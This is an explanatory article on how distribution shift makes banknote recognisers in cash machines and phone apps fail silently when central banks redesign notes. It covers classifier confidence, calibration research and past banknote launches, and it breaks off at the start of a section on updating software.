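# Distribution shift and silent failure in machine-learning systems when a routine input changes: the case of redesigned banknotes

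## What a recogniser learns and what a new banknote changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Spam filters encounter it when senders change their wording, and cash machines encounter it when a central bank redesigns a note. Banknotes are convenient to study because the change has a known date and people rarely disagree about what a note is worth.

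A model with no example of the new note in its training data may reject it, a loud failure that the customer notices at once. It may also match the note to an old one and return a wrong answer that looks like any other answer. This silent failure can go on for weeks before anyone finds it.

### Cash machines and phone apps

Banknote recognisers come in two main kinds. The older kind is the banknote validator, the sensor and software in a cash machine, ticket machine or sorting machine that recognise a note and check that it is genuine. *A Survey on Banknote Recognition Methods by Various Sensors* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2017) divides research on these machines into recognising notes, detecting counterfeits, reading serial numbers and sorting out worn notes. *A High Performance Banknote Recognition System* defines recognition as finding the note's type, the direction in which it entered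 the machine and its date of issue. A note can enter face up or face down, with either end first, so each type produces four different images.

A validator usually reads more than visible light. In *Upgraded banknotes*, Giesecke+Devrient, a German company that supplies central banks with notes and processing machines, mentions ultraviolet and infrared sensors, each of which examines a particular feature because one sensor usually cannot capture them all. The validator's software may combine learned models with rules that engineers set by hand, such as the permitted size of a note.

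The newer kind of recogniser is the phone app that tells blind people what a note is worth. It has only a camera image, often blurred, badly lit or partly covered by a hand. *BankNote-Net* (Oviedo, Vinnakota and colleagues, 2022) presents 24,826 such photographs, collected for Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that describes a user's surroundings aloud. The photographs cover 17 currencies and 112 denominations, and the model has 224 classes because it treats the front and back of each note separately. Only one or two people photographed each currency, which limits the variety of phones and backgrounds in the data.

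### From an image to an answer

Both kinds of system can contain a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Training one takes a large set of images, each with a label that gives the correct class. Schulte, Staps and Lampe (2019), in *A feasibility study of deep neural networks for the recognition of banknotes*, built a classifier for euro notes from more than 400,000 images that cash machines had recorded in ordinary service. Their list had 40 classes: ten notes, each in four orientations. It treated the first and second series of the 5-euro note as different notes, and did the same for the 10 and the 20. (A note series is one generation of a currency's designs, and two series often circulate together.)

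The classifier works in steps. A neural network turns the image into 2,048 numbers, which the field calls features and which respond to things like edges and contours. A last layer then combines the features into 40 scores, one for each class. The scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a final formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If the scores are $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the probability of class $k$ is

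$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, for the 20, the 50 and the 100, and an image produces the scores 4, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The classifier returns the class with the largest probability, the 20, and that probability is its confidence. Because the probabilities of the listed classes always add up to one, the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these", which is one reason high confidence can mislead.

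Training sets the numbers inside the network, its parameters. For each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, a loss function $\ell$ measures how bad the output $f(x_i)$ was, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters little by little to bring down the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Schulte and colleagues started with a network that had already learned its features from over a million everyday photographs and retrained only the last layer, using batches of 300 notes for up to 10,000 rounds.

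This procedure includes no definition of a banknote, so any feature that separates the labelled classes lowers the loss, whether or not a person would think it relevant. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

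### What test accuracy covers

Developers normally keep part of the labelled data out of training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. Schulte and colleagues held back a tenth of the images in each class. Their classifier reached 100% accuracy with all the remaining images and the longest training.

The perfect score came from a test set containing only notes that the machine's existing software had already recognised correctly, so the hardest notes, such as those with large folded corners, were missing. The test set also predated the new 100- and 200-euro notes, which the European Central Bank issued in May 2019, so it included only the first-series versions of both. The score therefore does not show how well the recogniser would handle the new notes.

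Held-back data come from the same source as the training data, so they measure how well the model does on more data of the same kind. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how developers often assume that training data, test data and data in use all come from one distribution. This is usually called the closed-world assumption, and it fails every time a central bank issues a new design.

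### Four ways in which the notes can change

$P(x, y)$ is the probability, in the training data, of an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and $Q(x, y)$ is the same probability in use. Distribution shift means that $P(x, y) \neq Q(x, y)$. Little more follows without some assumption about how the two differ. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which the correct label for every cat becomes "dog" overnight, and the label for every dog becomes "cat", while the pictures stay the same. No method that uses only the pictures could detect this change. Researchers therefore split the joint probability into two factors and ask which one changed.

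**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs while the correct answer for any given input stays the same:

$$Q(x) \neq P(x), \qquad Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$$

When a banknote of an existing denomination is redesigned, the old images keep their label and a new kind of image is added under it. The National Bank of Ukraine's *NBU Puts New 20 Hryvnia Banknote into Circulation* (2018) reports that a new 20-hryvnia note became legal tender on 25 September 2018, while the 2003 design stayed valid with no end date. The change can also be much smaller. UNN's *New 200-hryvnia banknotes with the slogan "Glory to Ukraine!" are being introduced* (2026) reports a modified 200-hryvnia note whose new feature is a patriotic slogan. Whether such an addition causes errors depends on which features the classifier uses, and its owner can find out only by testing.

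A banknote redesign is a covariate shift that the standard remedy cannot correct. That remedy is to retrain the model with each training image weighted by $Q(x)/P(x)$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the probability densities of the training data and the new data, so that images typical of the new data count for more. For images of the new design, $P(x)$ is zero and the weight is infinite. The method fails because the training set contains no images of the new note to reweight.

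The result also depends heavily on how the developers defined the classes. If one class covers every 20-hryvnia note, a classifier may still identify the new design correctly, perhaps from the numerals. If each version has its own class, as in the systems of Schulte and colleagues and of Oviedo and colleagues, the model has no class for the new version, though the closest match it finds may happen to have the right value.

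**Label shift** is a change in the proportions of the classes while each class looks the same as before:

$$Q(y) \neq P(y), \qquad Q(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y)$$

The mix of banknotes in use changes every year around the holidays. GMA News' *Fresh banknotes, coins enough for holiday season* reports, from the central bank's figures for 2019 to 2021, that demand for cash in the Philippines climbs from October to December, and that among notes it is highest for the 1,000-, 100- and 50-peso. Such a change can lower accuracy even though the model treats each note as it did before. If a classifier misreads 1% of 50-peso notes and 0.1% of all others, its overall error rate goes from 0.19% to 0.37% when the share of 50s rises from 10% to 30%.

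Real cases rarely involve only one kind of shift. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issues about 100 million new notes a year for festive seasons and gets many of them back soon afterwards. Those notes change the proportions of the classes a machine sees. They also change how each class looks, because they are crisper than the worn notes the machine usually handles. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that assuming covariate shift alone or label shift alone is too narrow for many practical tasks, and studies a broader type in which one follows the other.

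**Concept shift** is a change in the correct answer for an unchanged input. In its pure form:

$$Q(x) = P(x), \qquad Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$$

When a central bank withdraws a note, the correct answer for it can change even though the note looks the same. The National Bank of Ukraine's *About Banknotes* lists 1-, 2-, 5- and 10-hryvnia notes, in designs from 2003 to 2007, that ceased to be legal tender on 2 March 2026. India withdrew its 500- and 1,000-rupee notes at a few hours' notice in November 2016. A classifier will go on recognising a withdrawn note with full confidence. It still identifies the note correctly, but its answer is wrong for someone who wants to know how much they can pay with it. Developers who use a classifier to identify the design and a separate table to list which designs are valid can deal with a withdrawal by editing the table.

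A **new denomination** is a bigger change than any of these. Ukraine issued its first 2,000-hryvnia note on 4 September 2026, according to LB.ua's *Ukraine Puts 2,000-Hryvnia Banknote Into Circulation* (2026). A classifier trained before then has no class for the note, so any value it gives is wrong and the best it can do is reject the note. Hodge and colleagues count an added class as a kind of label shift, but it is better to treat the two separately. The usual correction for label shift estimates the new class proportions from the model's own predictions, and *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that this works only if the new data contain no category absent from training.

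### Sudden and gradual change

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes abrupt change, where one distribution replaces another at once, from gradual change, where the two coexist and the new one takes a growing share. Withdrawing a note is an abrupt change, since the correct answer for that note changes at midnight. A redesign is mostly gradual because old and new notes circulate together. Ukrainian banks, for example, stopped paying out the older 20- and 100-hryvnia notes in January 2023 and the older 500s in August 2024, but these notes remain legal tender, so machines must still accept them alongside their replacements.

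Gradual change makes failure harder to see. Let $\alpha$ be the share of new notes among those that a machine receives. Its overall accuracy is then

$$(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, a_{\text{new}}$$

where $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are its accuracies on old and new notes. If one note in a hundred is new and the machine gets every one of them wrong, a classifier that was perfect still scores 99%. An operator who watches only the average could take this for an ordinary bad week.

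### Loud and silent failure

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, contrast machine learning with ordinary software, where an input of the wrong type often triggers a warning or stops the program. They write that learned systems "tend to fail silently". A classifier accepts any image of the right dimensions and always returns a class. They add that distributions shift all the time and that many shifts do little damage, so an alarm at every change would be useless. An operator needs to detect harmful shift, the kind that lowers accuracy.

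Silent failure is common among publicly known AI incidents. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 incidents with verifiable public sources and classed 19, or 53%, as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The sample is small. It also cannot include failures that nobody has found yet, so the real share may well be higher.

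To avoid wrong answers, a developer can add a reject option, which makes the system decline to answer when an input looks doubtful. Schulte and colleagues' system rejects any note it identifies with a confidence at or below a threshold. Oviedo and colleagues tuned their model so that its answers at a confidence of 0.99 or above would be right as often as possible. A reject option replaces some silent failures with loud ones, and the two kinds of failure affect different people.

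| | The decision was right | The decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused** | A cheque or a foreign note comes back. The person who inserted it loses a little time. | A genuine note comes back (loud failure). The customer cannot pay or deposit it; the operator may lose a sale and has to deal with the complaint. |
| **Accepted** | A genuine note counts at its true value. Nobody loses. | A note counts at the wrong value, or something that is not money counts as money (silent failure). The customer loses if the value is too low, the operator if it is too high. |

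When a phone app accepts a note, it speaks a value aloud. If the value is wrong, the blind user is usually the one who loses money, by handing over too much or taking too little change, and may have no way to check. If the app stays silent, the user can take another photograph or ask somebody.

A validator may also treat a genuine new note as a suspected counterfeit, which is worse for the customer than a refusal. It classifies the note first and then runs the authenticity checks for that class, which a new note placed in an old class will probably fail. Giesecke+Devrient warn of a similar confusion when a new series differs from the old one in only one feature, and recommend that at least two features differ. Under the European Central Bank's rules, as Schulte and colleagues describe them, the machine returns an object it does not recognise as a euro note but keeps a suspected counterfeit.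 The account holder gets no credit, and the note must reach the national authorities within 20 working days. A customer with a genuine note could therefore lose the use of the money because the classifier assigned the note to an old class when it should have rejected it.

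## Predicting how a model will answer an input it has never seen

A machine may return a new note, keep it as a suspected counterfeit or credit the wrong amount, depending on the scores its classifier gives to an image unlike anything in its training data. A developer who knows the classes and the features the model relies on can often guess which wrong answer is likely. The model's confidence in that answer is harder to predict, and researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about it.

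### A wrong answer with no sign of doubt

Take an invented currency with notes of 5, 10, 20 and 50, and a classifier with one class for each. The 10 is red and the 20 is blue. An image of a familiar 10 produces the scores (1, 9, 2, 0), in order of value, and softmax turns the score for "10" into a probability of

$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{1}+e^{9}+e^{2}+e^{0}} \approx \frac{8103.1}{8114.2} \approx 0.9986$$

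The central bank then issues a new blue 10. An image of it produces the scores (2, 3, 9, 1). The same formula gives "20" a probability of about 0.996 and the correct answer, "10", about 0.002. A machine that refused every note with a confidence below 0.99 would accept both notes.

To see where such scores come from, suppose that the last layer uses only two features, the main colour and the printed numeral. Each feature adds something to the score of each class:

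| | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral "10" | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old 10 (numeral + red)** | **1** | **9** | **2** | **0** |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| **New 10 (numeral + blue)** | **2** | **3** | **9** | **1** |

The numeral still favours the right answer, but the colour has a larger effect and favours whichever class had that colour in the training data.

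Training can easily produce weights like these. The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Its slope with respect to the correct class's score is that probability minus one. For the familiar 10 the slope is about −0.0014, and the algorithm changes the parameters in proportion to it. Once the colour alone has brought the probability close to one, training adds almost no more weight to the numeral. Test accuracy would be excellent however much weight the numeral had, since every test image comes from the old series.

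Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 9 from each score of the familiar note gives (−8, 0, −7, −9), which produces the same probabilities as before. An image that fits every class badly can therefore get the same confidence as a near-perfect match if it fits one class much less badly than the rest.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe a more general way in which confidence can miss a change. A model's confidence is a single number computed from what may be hundreds of features. To a first approximation, only one direction of change in an image's features raises or lowers it. In one common image network with 768 features, that leaves 767 directions in which an image can change slightly without affecting the confidence. This holds only for small changes, and a redesign may be a large one. But the other directions do contain useful information.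 Shin and Kim took those along which the training images vary least, measured how far along them each new image lay from training images of the predicted class, and combined this distance with the confidence. Across five networks, the combination separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images.

### How much real networks rely on colour

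The invented classifier relies heavily on colour, but real ones may not. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) describes an experiment that closely parallels recolouring a banknote. Researchers changed the leaf colour by hand in a few photographs of trees and gave the results to ResNet-50, a widely used image network. In training photographs, maples often have red or yellow leaves and oaks often have green ones. Recolouring switched two predictions from maple to oak and two others from oak to maple. For three more oaks, it raised the probability of "maple" without changing the answer. Colour clearly mattered, but the sample is tiny and at least some of the answers had low confidence, including a correctly identified maple with a probability of only about 15%.

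Larger measurements suggest that networks usually rely more on shape than on colour. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested whether networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, depend mainly on texture, as researchers had long suspected. The test removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained for each of 1,000 classes. The network relied more on local shape than on texture in 88.0% of the classes, and more on local shape than on colour in 94.2%. It relied unusually strongly on colour for some classes, including sunglasses, ladles and coffeepots.

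These figures may not carry over to banknotes. Most currencies give each denomination its own main colour, whereas a coffeepot can be any colour. Colour is therefore a much better guide to a banknote's class, and a classifier is more likely to learn to rely on it. General studies cannot show how far a particular banknote classifier depends on colour, but its developer can easily test this by recolouring images of existing notes, or turning them grey, and counting how many answers change.

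### Why confidence can rise with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of classifiers can become more confident the further an image lies from their training data. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many image networks consist of little more than weighted sums with ReLUs between them.

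The proof starts from the fact that such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside one region, every score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

$$f_k(z) = \langle v_k, z\rangle + a_k$$

Multiplying all the values of an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves the input outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

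In this last region, the lead of class $k$ over class $l$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k - v_l,\, x\rangle + (a_k - a_l)$$

The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second stays fixed. If $k$ is the class with the largest value of $\langle v_k, x\rangle$, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and softmax turns an unlimited lead into certainty:

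$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

With two classes and a lead of $0.1\alpha - 1$, for example, the confidence rises from 50% at $\alpha = 10$ to about 98% at $\alpha = 50$ and 99.99% at $\alpha = 100$, even though the input is no more like a member of the class.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, because two such classes could remain tied however large $\alpha$ becomes. Hein and colleagues regard this condition as very weak. The theorem holds only for "almost any" $x$, since exact ties are possible in rare directions. The more serious restriction is that $\alpha$ must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

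They tested how much this matters by multiplying the pixel values in images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The enlarged values mostly fell outside the permitted range, so the researchers also brought them back inside it. On each of the four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%. Limiting the range of pixel values therefore does not by itself prevent overconfidence, although people do not deliberately give cash machines random noise.

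The proof also shows that temperature scaling, a popular correction, does not solve the problem. This method divides all the scores by a constant before softmax, and developers choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. If the top score's lead over the others grows without limit, it still does so after division by a constant. Some other classifiers do not become confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, an older type in which each training example affects the scores only for nearby inputs, all the scores approach zero far from the data, so the class probabilities approach equality.

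### What happened to confidence in experiments

Hein and colleagues also gave their digit classifier images that did not show digits. No answer could be right, so a useful classifier would have had low confidence on every image.

| Images given to the digit classifier | Average confidence | Share accepted by a threshold that accepts 95% of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.991 | 95% |
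| Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 37.4% |
| Clothing | 0.654 | 12.1% |
| Photographs in grey | 0.492 | 0.3% |

Confidence was highest for the unfamiliar images that most resembled the training data. A redesigned banknote looks far more like an old note than a photograph looks like a digit, so a model trained on old notes may be highly confident about the new one even when it is wrong.

The remedy proposed by Hein and colleagues has the same weakness. They added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers to them. This lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other kinds of object, the average stayed at 0.764. Training on noise reduced confidence on images with a very different structure from CIFAR-10's, but not on images with a similar structure.

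The following year, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), which tested whether confidence stays calibrated under distribution shift. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To measure calibration, they grouped the answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers. They applied seven methods to digits, photographs, text and online advertising data. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, each at five levels of strength.

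As the distortions grew stronger, accuracy fell and confidence became a less reliable guide to accuracy with every method tested. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the median gap between confidence and accuracy across the distortions was 12.7 percentage points, and for a quarter of the distortions it was at least 28.8 points. Temperature scaling cut these figures to 4.9 and 18.0. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, did best, with 3.7 and 11.0. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but each added network increases the computation needed to run the system.

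The advertising experiment comes closest to a routine change of input. Each advert had category codes, and Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of them with new ones to imitate codes that appear and disappear over time. On these data, temperature scaling produced worse probabilities than no correction. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model calibrated on old inputs will stay calibrated when the inputs change.

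The results varied more on wholly unfamiliar data. With most methods, a digit classifier was highly confident when it received images of letters. Text classifiers did better. With most methods, they spread their probabilities most evenly on sentences unrelated to the training topics. Only the ensembles were consistently less certain on messages about related but untrained topics than on messages about familiar ones. In a further test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria also received DNA from 60 others, roughly as a cash machine receives unfamiliar notes when a central bank issues a new denomination. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

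Classifiers have since become extremely confident on familiar inputs. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on preventing others from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 model. The invented blue note's confidence of 0.996 would be unusually low for such a model, so a stricter limit might catch the error. That limit would also refuse every ordinary input on which the winning class was barely ahead, which works out at a confidence below about 73%. On the paper's benchmarks, these made up between 2.4% and 13.4% of ordinary inputs.

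### Drift towards a cautious answer

By 2023 it was a common view that neural networks are erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argued that for inputs with many dimensions, such as images, the outputs often drift towards one constant answer instead. This is the best answer available to a model that ignores its input altogether:

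$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f, y_i)$$

If a classifier trained with the usual loss has to give the same answer for every input, its best answer is the share of each class in the training labels. In the euro data of Schulte and colleagues, the number of images per class ranged from 291 to 54,091, out of more than 400,000. A network whose output drifted all the way to this constant answer would therefore favour the largest class, one orientation of the 50-euro note, with a confidence below 14%. Any sensible reject option would refuse an input at that confidence, which would make the failure visible.

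Kang and colleagues tested their idea on eight datasets, with changes that included noise, drawings in place of photographs, and product reviews by different customers. They measured how unfamiliar each new set was by training a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the network's outputs came, on average, to the constant answer.

They then looked inside the networks. The weights in each layer respond strongly to patterns that are common in the training data and weakly to others, so the features of an unfamiliar image tended to shrink as they passed through the later layers. The output then came mostly from the biases, which are fixed numbers that the network adds at each layer whatever the input. The biases on their own produced an output very close to the constant answer.

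In the invented currency, if the biases are zero and the features of the familiar 10 shrink to a tenth of their size, the scores become (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0) and the confidence drops from 99.86% to 43%. Hein and colleagues multiplied the input until the scores were far apart, and Kang and colleagues found real images for which the scores moved closer together, but the softmax formula is the same in both cases.

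A network's drift toward a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs does not by itself prevent errors, because an ordinary classifier still returns the class with the largest probability, however small. Kang and colleagues made use of the drift by training a network to predict a reward for each possible action: 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a network that ignored the image would predict an average reward of −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for declining. As noise made the images less familiar, the network declined more often, while a standard classifier never did.

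### When drift fails

Kang and colleagues reported exceptions to this rule. Images that an algorithm had altered to mislead the network produced larger features than normal images did, and outputs further from the constant answer. Another exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its estimates drifted as expected when the researchers blurred the faces, but when they added speckled noise, the features grew and the estimated ages went up. Kang and colleagues were not sure why, but suggested that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, in which case it responded to the noise as if it were a familiar cue.

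*Exactness at Inference* (2026) maintains that Hein and Kang are both right, each under different conditions. Of the reasons it gives for why a network may drift, the best is that distant inputs may produce only weak features. The other two do not explain much. Softmax probabilities have an upper limit, but a confidence of 100% is within that limit. Many networks have normalisation layers that keep the features within bounds, but Kang and colleagues found similar drift in networks with and without them.

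It also fits the experiments with letters and clothing. An unfamiliar image with many of the strokes and curves of a digit will activate the features that the network uses for digits. Work by Pearce and colleagues from 2021 supports this view. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), a paper on finding medical terms in text, summarizes their conclusion: the main problem with softmax confidence is that unfamiliar inputs can have nearly the same final features as familiar ones, and the growth of confidence at great distances matters less.

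A prediction for a redesigned banknote should rest on how the new design overlaps with the old series. If the new 10 shares the colour or layout of the old 20, a confident wrong answer is likely. If it resembles no existing note, the features will probably be weak and the confidence low, so a reject option has a good chance of working. This is an inference, since the experiments used digits, faces and everyday photographs. Confidence that is low on average can also be dangerously high for individual images. Schulte and colleagues' network gave confidences above 0.98 to five test images that were not euro notes, one of them above 0.997.

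### Whether multimodal models remove the problem

A multimodal model, which is a language model that accepts images as well as text, does not have to choose from a fixed list of denominations. In principle, it could read the numeral on an unfamiliar note or reply that it does not recognise the design. This freedom also makes such models harder to compare with ordinary classifiers. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that published comparisons conflict because researchers run the tests differently. Some methods overstate the models' performance and others understate it. One problem is that some tests discard any answer that is not on the list of classes.

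Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Jawahar (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, tested nine models whose weights anyone can download on 150 images of banknotes, 30 each from India, the United States, the United Kingdom, the euro area and Hungary. For each image, they asked about the note's value, its denomination and origin, its visual elements, and any serial number or security features. They scored how closely the spelling of each answer matched a reference answer, with 1 for a perfect match, and separately used a second language model to judge whether the answer was correct.

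The spelling scores were all poor, from 0.16 to 0.28, while the judge's scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.98. The two measures disagreed sharply. Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, got 0.98 from the judge but only 0.24 for spelling, and LLaVA-LLaMA3 had the best spelling score, 0.28, but only 0.30 from the judge. The judge's score is probably the better guide, because the spelling score penalises a correct answer given in a long sentence. The judge gave the next best model after Gemma-3-27B 0.58, and six of the nine models 0.40 or less. Gemma-3-27B was also the slowest, at 16 seconds per question, which is a long wait for someone holding a note up to a camera at a shop counter.

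One model in the test attributed a Hungarian note to Serbia, although the name of Hungary's central bank was printed on it. Dasgupta and colleagues suspect that the model failed to read the name and relied on the note's resemblance to others in its training data. Blurred images and folds that covered the numeral caused other mistakes. The test did not separate new designs from old ones, and its scores combine questions about the note's value with much less important ones, so it cannot show how often a multimodal model would misread a redesigned note.

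No published study seems to have tested newer commercial models on banknotes. The nearest evidence is *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which tested five leading models of the time on pictures of familiar objects with one detail altered, such as a flag with an extra stripe, a three-legged bird or an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05%, and about three quarters of their answers to these would have been correct for the originals.

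Models have improved since then, but the weakness remains. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of original and altered pictures. The models' average counting accuracy was 91.6% on the originals and 49.5% on the altered versions, compared with 97.5% for people on the altered versions. Of the models' wrong answers, 77% gave the usual count for the object. The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for most of the tests, but switching it on in four open models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3.8 percentage points.

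The error rate depends on the subject of the image. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the expected but wrong answer to 84.5% of counting questions about altered images, compared with 14.5% of questions about industrial images. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered flags, which are flat printed designs like banknotes, was relatively high at 78%.

Models seem to miscount partly because they recognise the object. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) similarly reports that flipping some of Vo and colleagues' pictures and giving the objects unfamiliar names raised the accuracy of 14 models from 11.6% to 20.7%. Alzahrani and colleagues also tried warning the models that some images had unusual counts and telling them to count only what was there. This raised accuracy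 to 53.8%, the same 4.3-point gain as blurring.

Colour may mislead these models less than it misleads the invented classifier. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) tested several models on pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour. They gave the colour in the picture more than 80% of the time when asked for the colour of "this" object. But a model can name a colour correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *ColorBench* (2025) found that removing colour lowered the accuracy of multimodal models on most tasks, but raised it on tasks where the colours were misleading. A blue 10 is misleading in this way if the currency's 20s have always been blue. A model that reads the numeral will identify the note correctly. The risk of error is greatest when a thumb or a fold covers the numeral and only the colour and general design are visible.

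## Preparing for an announced change: what past banknote launches show

A central bank normally announces a new banknote before issuing it, so the owner of a recogniser can test how the machine responds to the note. The steps, in order, are to learn the date, obtain sample notes, record sensor data from them, update and test the software, install it on every machine, and tell users what will not work yet. Launches since 2013 in the euro area, India, Australia, Japan and Ukraine show where this process goes wrong. In most of them, the problems came in the later steps, after makers had the notes.

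### How much notice a central bank gives

Machine owners want as much notice as possible, but new US banknote designs typically become public only six to eight months before issue, according to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's web page *Currency Redesign*. The bureau, which prints the notes, argues that releasing designs earlier would help counterfeiters and cause confusion in the market.

Other countries give less notice. The Bank of Canada (2026) unveiled a new 20-dollar note on 3 September 2026 and planned to test it in cash-handling machines before releasing it. AM800 CKLW (2026), a Canadian radio station, reported a release date of February 2027, about five months after the unveiling. The National Bank of Ukraine presented its 2,000-hryvnia note on 10 July 2026 and issued it eight weeks later, on 4 September (ВолиньPost, *Банкнота 2000 гривень з'явилася в обігу*, 2026).

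India withdrew banknotes in November 2016 with almost no notice, so engineers had to adapt the country's cash machines to the replacements while people were already queuing for cash.

Secrecy can delay the technical work even when the date is public. РБК-Україна's *Чи прийматимуть банкомати нову купюру 2000 грн* (2026), a news report from July, says that the design of the 2,000-hryvnia note was classified until its presentation, and that the law barred the National Bank from giving the note's parameters to the companies that service cash machines before then.

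The euro area let manufacturers test the new 10-euro note before the public saw the design. Starting on 9 December 2013, they could test notes from trial print runs, but only on the premises of the national central banks, according to ATM Marketplace's *European ATM operators prepare for new €10 banknote* (2013). The public unveiling followed five weeks later, on 13 January 2014. Supervised testing like this gives manufacturers extra time while the notes stay under the central bank's control.

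### Obtaining notes and recording sensor data

A published picture of a new note is of limited use to validator makers because it does not show how the inks and security features respond to ultraviolet or infrared light. Makers need to pass real notes through the validator's sensors, in all four orientations, and store the results.

Some features are new to every manufacturer. ВолиньPost reports that the 2,000-hryvnia note is the first in the world with an Anima Colour security strip, on which the image changes as the note tilts. No manufacturer could have measured that strip on another currency.

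Sample notes need to be varied as well as numerous. From the day of the unveiling, manufacturers, banks and service companies in the euro area could borrow new 10-euro notes from seven full-scale print runs. Notes from different runs can vary slightly in colour or in the position of the print, and software adjusted to a single run might reject some notes from the others. However, no worn notes exist before the launch. If a recogniser is prepared entirely on crisp samples, its input will change a second time, more slowly, as the new notes become creased and dirty.

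The time that makers had with the notes or their data varied widely:

| New note | First chance to test the note or its data | Issue | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 euros | 9 December 2013 | 23 September 2014 | Nine and a half months |
| 5 Australian dollars | December 2015 | Early September 2016 | About nine months |
| 2,000 hryvnias | August 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Five weeks at most |

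The Ukrainian figure was an improvement, although it looks poor. The National Bank planned to supply the data free of charge in August, and told journalists that it had never done this before issuing a note.

The Australian figure suggests that nine months' access to a note is not always enough. Many machines refused the new 5-dollar note, and Sanford (2016), in *Vending Machines Are Rejecting Australias Redesigned 5 Banknote*, reports a dispute over who was to blame. Nick Aronis, president of the National Vending Association, complained that manufacturers had limited time to develop new software. The Reserve Bank of Australia replied that it had begun consulting the industry years earlier, first made notes available to all equipment manufacturers in October 2014, and supplied the actual notes for testing in December 2015. Both accounts may be accurate, since a manufacturer can finish its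 software on time while tens of thousands of machines still need the update.

### Updating and testing the software

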